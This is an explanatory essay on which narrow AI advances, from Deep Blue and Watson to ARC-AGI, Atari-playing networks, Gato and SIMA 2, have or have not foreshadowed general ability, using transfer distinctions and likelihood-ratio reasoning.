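# Which narrow AI advances have predicted general ability, and which have not

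## What it means for a narrow advance to predict general ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced partly through narrow jumps, which are large, fast gains on one task or family of tasks. The best-known came in chess, Atari video games, the board game Go, protein folding, arithmetic, coding and research mathematics. People have often taken such a jump as a sign that general ability is near. General ability means competence across many different tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for.

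Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes the "first-step fallacy", the belief that any improvement in a program, however trivial, moves the field along a continuum towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this belief decades ago, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's text generator GPT-3. GPT-3 now looks more like a real first step than Deep Blue does, because general-purpose systems, many of them text generators at heart, pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Dreyfus was right that a narrow advance need not be a step towards general AI,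 but some may have been, and it is difficult to tell which.

### How the systems learn

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are programs made of simple units in layers, joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths when the network makes mistakes, so the network learns patterns from data without a programmer writing the rules. In reinforcement learning, the network learns from rewards or penalties for what it does, such as a point for winning a game, rather than from worked examples.

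A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text, typically by predicting missing words. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), by a Stanford study panel, explains that a good model rates "book" as a more likely ending than "bicycle" for a sentence that begins "I really enjoyed reading your". Developers build such a model in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses the most computing power. Pretraining exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model on additional data to fit it to a particular use, such as reading X-rays.

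Developers often add reinforcement learning after pretraining. It is easiest to apply to checkable tasks, where a computer can mark the answer right or wrong, such as games, programming and formal proofs. Many of the famous advances happened on these tasks, which is a reason for some caution about what they imply for the rest of human work.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks are easy to run and the same for everyone, and Chollet credits them with much of the field's progress in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). But their names can mislead. The best machines had outscored people on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" by 2021, but Mitchell argues that they were still far from the general command of language its name suggests. Some had used statistical shortcuts to get the right answers.

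### What counts as general, and as dangerous

People take a chess victory as a sign of wider intelligence because in humans it is one. Nobody is born knowing chess, as Chollet points out, so a person who plays well must have acquired the skill through a general capacity to learn. A program's makers can instead build in knowledge of the game or supply unlimited practice until it plays as well as they like, so its skill may reflect their intelligence rather than its own.

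A definition of general ability has to include tasks that nobody prepared the system for. Chollet distinguishes the ability to handle situations new to the system from the stricter ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developers. He also grades generalisation by how far it extends. An image classifier that sorts unfamiliar photographs of cats and dogs, after training on many others, shows local generalisation. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalisation. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. A narrow advance does not by itself show more than local generalisation.

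Researchers disagree about how broad an AI system's abilities must be to count as general. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems against that standard from 0% to 100%. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues prefer a profile of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose using unpublished tasks to compare a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose work is summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object to any two-way split between narrow and general and propose five levels. Level two is mastery of one family of tasks, such as board games, and level five covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks. *AI Must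 Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects comparison with humans because it considers human cognition not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

We can ask what a narrow advance predicts without settling this, by looking at whether ability spreads beyond the original task, and how far. A profile of abilities or a ladder of levels suits that question better than a single threshold, particularly since current systems are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged", meaning that the same system can excel on a hard benchmark and fail at something basic.

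Dangerous generality is a different threshold, meaning ability broad enough to cause severe harm by many routes or to take over the research that produces stronger AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* examines routes including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A system could cross this threshold well short of human breadth, for example if it could run an AI laboratory's research programme but could not make coffee. Conversely, a system that could only find flaws in software might be very dangerous without being general at all, and measurements designed to detect breadth would miss that danger.

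### Five things that "it transferred" can mean

People argue about narrow advances largely because they use one word for different events. Suppose a laboratory has trained a network to play bridge at champion level.

- *System transfer*: the trained system itself does other tasks, with little or no further training. After an afternoon's practice the bridge network plays strong poker.
- *Method transfer*: the same recipe, trained afresh, works on other problems. The laboratory applies its bridge recipe to a blank network and railway timetables, and gets a superb timetabler that cannot play cards.
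- *Training transfer*: training a model on one subject raises its scores on others. The laboratory drills a language model on bridge problems, and the model's marks in a law exam go up.
- *By-product ability*: a skill appears although nobody trained for it specifically. A language model that has only ever practised predicting text turns out to bid sensibly at bridge.
- *Shared rise*: scores on different benchmarks go up together from model to model, whatever the cause. Over ten successive models, bridge scores and translation scores climb in step.

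One event can show several of these at once, but none of them guarantees any other. Method transfer without system transfer is a familiar pattern; of the program that mastered Go, AI100's panel wrote that the methodology was general "but the Go player was not". A method that transfers gives engineers a good tool and a fresh job for every new problem. (If an AI system could do the engineers' part as well, choosing the problem, setting up the reward and running the training, the distinction would lose much of its force. This is one reason to count AI research under dangerous generality.)

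System transfer does not guarantee method transfer either. A network trained on bridge may also play poker well because the games are similar, but the recipe that produced it may be useless for problems involving trains. System transfer does not guarantee training transfer, because the network may have studied every card game during pretraining and would have played poker just as well without the bridge training. To find out, the laboratory would have to test the network before and after the bridge training, or compare it with an otherwise identical network trained without bridge. Training transfer can also be real but small. If the law score rises from 40% to 44%, the bridge training has helped, but the model still performs poorly at law.

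Abilities that a model gains as a by-product of training are hard to extrapolate from. A model that learned bridge from text may be very bad at chess, and more bridge practice may improve only its bridge. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines emergent capabilities as ones that are hard to predict even with full information about the training, so the appearance of one is a poor guide to when the next will appear.

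Scores on two tasks can rise together across models even if no skill transfers between the tasks. If each new model is larger than the last, or if the developer trains every model on both bridge and translation, both scores will rise. Skill can also transfer without contributing to a shared rise. Suppose every laboratory gives its models the same amount of bridge training, and this adds four points to each model's law score. Because the gain is the same for every model, it doesn't explain why law scores rise from one model to the next.

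### Jumps as evidence

To say that a jump predicts general ability is to say that it is evidence of general ability to come. *Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences* takes from the philosophy of science the principle that a fact is evidence for a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of that hypothesis. A jump therefore counts only as far as it is likelier if general ability is coming than if it is not. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, and the rule for using the ratio is short:

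odds after the jump = odds before the jump × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to broad ability arriving within ten years. (Without a deadline, the prediction could never fail.) Out of 1,000 possible futures, broad ability arrives by then in 100 and does not in 900. Now suppose we see a narrow advance of a kind that occurs in 90% of the futures where broad ability follows and 60% of those where it does not. That makes 90 futures with both the advance and broad ability, and 540 with only the advance. The chance of broad ability, given the advance, is 90 out of 630, or about 14%. The advance has multiplied the odds by 1.5, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 6.

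If the jump instead occurs only 10% of the time when breadth does not follow, and the other figures stay the same, 90 futures still have both but only 90 have the jump alone. Seeing the jump then raises the chance of breadth from 10% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of 9.

In both examples, the jump was very likely if general ability was coming. The examples differed only in how likely the jump was otherwise, so arguments about any particular case should focus on that probability. A jump that a team could produce with special-purpose engineering would often happen anyway, as would a high score by a model that had seen the test questions during training. Success on unseen tasks by a system that nobody tuned for them is harder to explain without general ability, so it deserves a higher likelihood ratio.

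A weak sign can still be informative when it doesn't appear. In the 60% example, not seeing the jump would cut the chance of breadth from 10% to under 3%. Someone might reasonably think that an AI mastering some game is almost no evidence that general AI is near, but that AI's inability to master it is good evidence that general AI is far off.

The prior odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* describes a hypothetical match between a bullet and a gun with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If the gun is one of 100,000 equally likely candidates, the odds that it fired the shot are still only about 1 to 10. According to *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"*, an expert witness should give only the ratio, because the prior odds depend on information outside the expert's field. Likewise, two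 people who put the probability of general AI by a given date at 2% and 40% can agree on the factor by which a new result should change their odds.

The ratios for several jumps can be multiplied together only if the jumps are independent given the hypothesis. If they are, five weak jumps, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 10% to 46%, and a sixth would raise it above 50%. But jumps in AI are seldom independent. Mitchell notes that deep neural networks powered all the major advances of the 2010s, and several jumps with the same cause may provide little more evidence than one.

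### Why the famous cases are a poor sample

Counting how often general ability followed narrow advances would not give a reliable rate, because the advances that come to mind are the famous ones, which are not a representative sample.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes found the same error in research on why some poor countries grew fast. Scholars had studied the fast growers, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had repressed or co-opted their labour movements, so many scholars concluded that controlling labour helps growth. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) argues that researchers who look only at successes collect half the information they need. She scored developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation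 in growth among East Asian countries alone, but 7% in the wider sample, which included slow growers. In that wider sample, more repression went with slightly slower growth.

The missing AI cases include gains that people forgot because they led nowhere and made no headlines, and periods when systems became broader without any spectacular feat. The bias can run in either direction. If people remember a jump because breadth followed, the share of jumps followed by breadth will look too high. A medical paper, *How should we interpret conclusions of TKI-stopping studies*, illustrates this with a cameraman at kilometre 30 of a marathon. He counts 200 runners, hears that 100 finished, and concludes that half of all runners finish, although 1,000 had started. People also remember some jumps as cautionary tales because breadth did not follow, and a list of those will make the share look too low.

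Memory may distort the individual cases as well. Fischhoff (1975) found that people who knew how an episode had ended judged that ending to have been likelier all along, and overestimated what they would have known without being told. They were largely unaware of the effect. The finding is less well established than its reputation suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2021, and two failed ones, one of them from 2025. Still, it is an easy precaution to rely on what people wrote before the outcome, where it exists, over what they later recall having expected.

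Even a fair sample would be too small to give a reliable rate. Suppose breadth followed two of seven jumps. The rate would be 29%, but the standard 95% interval would run from about 4% to 71%, and reclassifying a single case would change the rate to 14% or 43%. Cases are easy to reclassify because a success for method transfer may be a failure for system transfer. Better evidence has to come from studying individual cases, either by giving the same trained network a second task or by changing one part of a model's training and measuring which other scores change.

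## Tasks once thought to need general intelligence: chess, quiz shows and puzzle tests

The oldest argument from a narrow jump to general ability treats certain tasks as proof of it:

1. People use general intelligence to do this task.
2. So anything that does the task has general intelligence.
3. A machine now does the task.
4. So the machine has general intelligence.

Concluding that a machine is generally intelligent because it has done one of these tasks is a claim about system transfer, since a generally intelligent machine should be able to do other things too. People often do use general intelligence for the task, and it is easy to check whether a machine has done it, but it doesn't follow that the task requires general intelligence. People use general intelligence to do long division, and a pocket calculator doesn't. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues warn in *The Defeat of the Winograd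 Schema Challenge* (2022) against assuming that a computer must do a task the way people do. Before a machine has done a task, though, the task can seem to require general intelligence because nobody has found another way to do it.

### Chess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. Programs that could beat everyone would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that he found this far-fetched even at the time.

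IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, explains how it worked. A supercomputer ran part of the calculation on chips designed for chess, and the machine examined 100 to 200 million positions a second, typically looking six to eight pairs of moves ahead. It scored positions with a function that combined more than 8,000 factors, according to Nielsen's *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* For example, a rook lost value if a pawn of its own colour blocked it, but lost less if the pawn could move aside by capturing. Machine learning was too primitive to help much. Grandmasters helped choose the openings and played practice games to expose weaknesses.

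Almost all the chess knowledge therefore came from people, and the machine could do nothing with it except choose moves. Davis noted that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. (It won't, because bishops move diagonally.)

Davis was writing after Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996. He thought Kasparov had done so by stepping outside the game to work out where the machine was weak, and that Hofstadter was therefore right in a deeper sense about the importance of abstraction. A year later Deep Blue won, with roughly twice the speed and more chess knowledge on its chips. Davis had allowed for this, arguing that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable than one who can't. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what general intelligence is good for, while Hofstadter's forecast was about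 what chess requires.

Few of Deep Blue's methods carried over to other problems either. Nielsen wrote that the technology proved "useful for chess and not much else", and that its search was not very different from that of many 1960s programs. AlphaGo differs because it learned to judge Go positions from examples and self-play. According to Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter himself later asked "so what?", because the victory revealed nothing about how Kasparov understood a chessboard. Faster chips and more hand-built knowledge would probably have beaten the champion at around that time whether or not general AI was on the way, so the likelihood ratio for Deep Blue's win is close to 1.

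### A quiz show

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The show looked less narrow than chess because its questions cover almost any subject and often use wordplay. Watson also learned from data in sources such as Wikipedia, whereas Deep Blue had relied on hand-built rules.

IBM then applied Watson to medicine, which in effect tested whether its methods would transfer, and the results were disappointing. The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer treatment before shelving it, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson Health business. Campbell had said in the *Scientific American* interview that much of what diagnosis involves is hard to capture in data. A *Jeopardy!* clue, by contrast, has a short answer that somebody has usually written down. The clues covered many subjects, but the task was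 the same each time, so Watson's success could easily be mistaken for evidence of a wide range of abilities.

### Pronouns and common sense

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test designed to measure common sense. It used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", where "it" is the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. People resolve the pronoun without noticing any ambiguity, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers. The test used one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so guessing would score 50%, while people score about 95%.

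The only formal Winograd schema competition, held in 2016, used a related set of pronoun problems. The best of the six systems entered scored 58%, and the others did no better than chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original schemas scored 57.1% in 2018. Pretrained language models fine-tuned on similar problems reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November.

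Hofstadter had also predicted this outcome, this time correctly. In a 2011 email to Davis, who wrote many of the schemas, he warned that the prize would attract engineers with "clever tricks" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, guessed that a smart graduate student could solve the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

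Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's creators, concluded that solving Winograd schemas does not show common sense. Simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the most widely used set. For example, "repaired" is associated with roofs and "removed" with fallen trees, so choosing between them requires no knowledge of storms. When another team corrected for such flaws and for lax scoring, performance dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't identify the right explanation for their choice.

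Yet pretrained language models like these did become broadly capable soon afterwards. Kocijan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that success on the trophy sentence was not even guaranteed to be progress towards reliable common sense. That was fair as a comment on the score, but the way the score was achieved was more informative. Systems built specifically for pronouns had failed for years, and then a model trained mostly to predict ordinary text succeeded after a modest amount of extra training. That would be much less likely if pretraining produced only narrow skills, so the method deserved more attention in 2019 than the 90% score did.

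### Chollet's repair

Deep Blue succeeded because its makers supplied the knowledge, and the pronoun systems had the help of extensive practice. Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence in 2019 that counts both against a system. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical terms, the idea for any one task is

intelligence ≈ difficulty of the generalisation ÷ (built-in knowledge + practice)

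and a system's intelligence is the average over a wide range of tasks. This replaces the faulty second premise with a better one. Skill at a task proves little, but something that quickly masters many unfamiliar tasks, without special help, probably does have general intelligence.

Chollet built a benchmark on this definition, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help, and the rules involve only basic ideas such as objects and counting.

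*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

Narrow programs can score well on the ARC puzzle tests. Programs that tried out large numbers of possible rules reached up to 50% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, when general-purpose language models scored near zero. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that scored 44% after training from scratch for an hour and a half on only ARC puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13.33% on the public puzzles of the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, without a neural network.

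### The o3 result

In December 2024 a general-purpose system, OpenAI's o3, got a high score on ARC-AGI. o3 was a language model trained to reason at length before answering. Earlier OpenAI models' scores had risen only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles withheld from the public, at a cost of about $27 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computing power it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

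The larger cost is an estimate, because OpenAI had not released its own figures. ARC Prize first put it at about $3,400 per puzzle and later at up to $30,000, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody could say how much it had helped.

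Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks. He speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning for one that fitted the puzzle, whereas earlier models could only retrieve patterns they had stored. But he did not consider o3 artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score under 30% on the next version of the test, where a smart person would score over 95%. He wrote that AGI would have arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

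His prediction about the next version was right, and if anything too generous. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% and 53% on the first version, depending on how long it reasoned, and no more than 3% on the second, which used the same coloured-grid format. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, also found that current methods do not generalise robustly from one version to another.

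### Two more versions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with simple video games with no stated rules or goal, so players have to explore to find out what to do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores players on action efficiency, the number of moves they need to solve a game they have never seen. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public.

Scores on all three versions started near zero and ended high. The December 2026 figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

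| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, grid puzzles (2019) | GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | o3 test version: 75.7% to 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder grid puzzles (2025) | Released o3: 3% at most (April 2025) | Contest winner: 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions (2026) | Best model: 0.51% (March 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3%, or 100% with a different set-up (December 2026) |

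Much of the rise in scores on the games came from the software around the models. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on the withheld games and 13.33% on the public ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored 95.35% on the public games when software made it write each game's rules as a program, test them against what happened, and use the program to plan.

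The set-up still mattered for stronger models. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the withheld games under ARC Prize's standard conditions, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% when it could also keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. With that extra memory, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency in moves to keep separating people from AI, but it did so for about six months.

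Even this does not fully test Chollet's definition, because counting moves measures practice within the game but leaves out what a model learned during pretraining and how much computing it does between moves.

### Whether wider gains followed

Broader advances followed the first jump in scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark. ARC Prize (2025) credits the benchmark with pinpointing the arrival of reasoning systems, which it ranks alongside the invention of language models, and later systems of this kind solved open problems in mathematics. Since o3 was already a general-purpose model, the jump was evidence about a method, and the method carried over to other subjects. But o3's score of 87.5% was a very poor guide to how well it would handle the next set of unfamiliar puzzles.

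The jump on the second version is a weaker sign. The winning score came from a contest where teams built systems for this benchmark, and the results are too recent for anything to have followed. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 87.22% with an openly available language model and attributed this to many separate design and training choices. According to Faisal, a network with only 76 million adjustable connections, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than the 24.03% that won the previous year's contest. If a network that small can score this well, the score alone is very little evidence of broad ability.

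On the third version, AI's wider gains came before gains on the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and still did badly on simple games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called its 7.8% score "scandalous" for such an able model. OpenAI blamed the test conditions, under which the model lost its earlier reasoning as it played. ARC Prize defends those conditions because they are the same for every company's models and because it thinks an AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Both positions are reasonable, but the low score was poor evidence that broad ability was far off. Someone using the benchmark as an early warning in July would have concluded that AI was much less capable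 than it was.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games are small and closed-ended, with fixed rules, unlike most of the real world. When it launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The foundation now uses the series to measure any remaining gap between AI and people, and replaces each version as AI catches up. Faisal reports that a fourth version, planned for early 2027, will require systems to come up with new ideas. If ordinary people also find those tasks hard, the series will no longer test Chollet's 2024 criterion for AGI, which depended on tasks that people find easy.

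## Reusing a trained network: Atari games and image recognition

The direct way to test system transfer is to give a trained network a second task. Researchers have done this many times with networks from two advances of the early 2010s, in playing Atari video games and in recognising photographs. The game-playing networks were almost useless outside the game they had learned, while the photograph networks became a standard starting point for other work on images. Both advances used the same basic type of neural network, so the network type cannot explain the difference.

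### How the deep Q-network learned to play

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that learned to play games on the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the 1980s, from only the pixels on the screen and the score. The program had no built-in information about what a ball or a spaceship was, or what each button did. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, called it the deep Q-network, after the usual symbol for the value of an action, Q.

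While it learns, the program repeats four steps:

1. It shrinks the last four frames to grey images 84 pixels square and passes them to the network. Four frames show which way things are moving, which a single frame would not.
2. The network produces one number for each action the game allows, of which there are between 4 and 18. Each number estimates how many points the player will go on to collect after that action, with later points counting for less.
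3. The program usually takes the action with the highest number. Sometimes it acts at random, in case there is something better to find.
4. It sees what happens and corrects its estimate for the action it took.

The correction moves the old estimate towards a target:

target = points just scored + 0.99 × highest value estimated for the next screen

Suppose the network estimates the value of moving left at 5.0. The paddle moves left, the ball breaks a brick for one point, and the network estimates the value of the best action on the next screen at 4.5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 4.5, or about 5.46, so training raises the 5.0 estimate a little. Over millions of such corrections, the estimates also rise for the earlier moves that led to the point. Because of the 0.99, a point 100 steps away counts for about 37% of a point now.

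Earlier attempts to combine this rule with neural networks were often unstable. DeepMind's program stored its most recent million frames and trained on random samples from them, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from well. A later version also calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, replaced only occasionally. Without that delay, raising an estimate tends to raise its target too, and both can keep rising.

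### One design, 49 networks

The first version beat all earlier learning programs on six of seven games and an expert human on three. In 2015 the team extended the test to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The program beat the best earlier methods on 43 of them and scored more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, and the program for the equivalent of 38 days.

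The program's worst result was on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires long-term planning. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, John Langford called the results unimpressive on about a quarter of the games. He suspected that the program explored only strategies close to those it already used, so it could not find ones that pay off after a long series of correct moves.

Still, the same design worked on boxing, driving and shooting games. The team had chosen its settings by trying them on five games, then kept them unchanged for the other 44. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* described the program as working "out of the box". By contrast, TD-Gammon had mastered backgammon in a similar way two decades earlier, but attempts to use its method for chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case.

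The team trained a new network from scratch for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, reports that a network trained for one game could not play another well. The 49 games are therefore good evidence of method transfer, at least among games with a screen and a score, but no evidence of system transfer.

### A slightly different Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained an AI player on the standard game, then altered the game without retraining it. The AI player used A3C, a learning method that was newer than the deep Q-network and that they considered the best of its kind.

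With the paddle moved up by a few pixels, the player averaged 0.6 points a game. It averaged 9.6 with a wall in the middle of the screen, and 6.8 with a target that jumped to a new place after each hit. The researchers' own program, the Schema Network, averaged 41.4, 35.2 and 21.4 on the same three versions. It learned rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and used them to plan. It didn't have to learn anything new for each version because those rules stayed the same.

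The comparison has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues worked for Vicarious, the company that built the Schema Network. They did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so we can't tell how much of its low score was due to the changes. They also trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, compared with 50 million for each deep Q-network. The Schema Network received a ready-made list of the objects on the screen. When A3C received similar information, its score with the raised paddle rose to 11.1, still far behind the Schema Network's.

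A further experiment avoids some of these problems. Kansky and colleagues made a version of the game where hitting bricks of certain colours lost a point, and trained both programs on it until they stopped improving. The bad bricks were scattered at random during training. For the test, all the good bricks were on one side and the bad ones on the other, so a program that had learned which colours to avoid would aim for the good side. The Schema Network did so and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference between the sides and averaged −3.8 when given only the images.

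A person who has learned Breakout would barely notice if the paddle were a few pixels higher. A3C seems to have learned which button to press for a given picture, but not that the paddle controls the ball. This would matter less in the original game, where the paddle never changes height.

### Learning a second game

One might instead keep training the network on another game, but this changes the connections that held the old skill, and performance on the first game can fall sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

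Progressive networks, invented in 2016, avoid forgetting by freezing the first network and adding a second one beside it, with links that let the second use what the first has learned. Kansky and colleagues point out that the number of connections grows with the square of the number of tasks. They also found that a progressive network trained on standard Breakout still needed a lot of further training to play well on a version with a wall in the middle.

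### Gato

Forgetting is less of a problem if the network learns all its tasks together. DeepMind tried this on a large scale with Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022, *A Generalist Agent*). Gato could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same fixed connections. It learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialist programs that had each mastered one task, so it still depended on hundreds of narrow learners.

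Gato reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 of the tasks. On Atari it matched or beat the average human on 23 games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44, so learning the other tasks at the same time made Gato worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues thought a bigger network might close the gap. They had kept Gato small, at 1.2 billion adjustable connections, so that it could control a robot in real time.

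Some people took this breadth as a sign that general AI was close. Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Tristan Greene, who reported the remark at the time in an opinion piece in Undark, disagreed and guessed that general AI would arrive in the early-to-mid 2100s. In *Scaling False Peaks*, Henney (2022) accepted that learning Space Invaders had not displaced Gato's ability to chat, but doubted that general intelligence is just a matter of doing enough separate tasks.

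Gato had trained on every task in its long list, so its performance on them could not settle this. Reed and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on four other tasks, which they had left out of the training. They fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each task and, for comparison, did the same with networks that had trained on less varied data or had no prior training.

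- Balancing a pole on a moving cart, in simulation: training on everything helped most.
- Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm: training on everything again helped most, though training on only text and images made the network worse than no training.
- Collecting apples in a simulated 3D world: training on similar 3D tasks was enough to get close to the maximum score. Training on only text and images also helped, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural.
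- The Atari game Boxing: no earlier training helped, and a network that started from nothing seemed to do best.

The Boxing result is striking because Gato had trained on dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looks too different from anything Gato had trained on. Transfer could be large when the new task was close to an old one. For example, Gato had only stacked red blocks on blue ones before it was fine-tuned on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated demonstrations. It then succeeded at the new task 60% of the time. A network trained on that task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts.

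Gato showed that one network can hold many skills, but it provided only patchy evidence that those skills help with new ones. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing a network between tasks. De Freitas was right that much larger models would become much more general, but the models that did so learned mainly from text. Text and images together made up only about 15% of Gato's training.

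### Players built on language models

Later game-playing agents start with a model that already contains broad knowledge about the world. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a text-and-image model that was then trained to control robots, play video games and operate computer screens. It succeeded at picking up objects 83% of the time in simulated rooms it had not been trained on.

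Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays 3D video games using the screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person would. The SIMA Team (2025, *SIMA 2*) fine-tuned a small version of Google's language model Gemini, mostly on recordings of people playing, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. SIMA 2 trained in ten virtual worlds, seven of them commercial games, and roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, which had no such language model.

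The more important test of transfer used games left out of training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 task types, while SIMA 1 did so in two. SIMA 2 also beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in ASKA, a Viking survival game. The tasks are hard for people new to the games, who succeeded on their first attempts at samples of the same tasks about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA.

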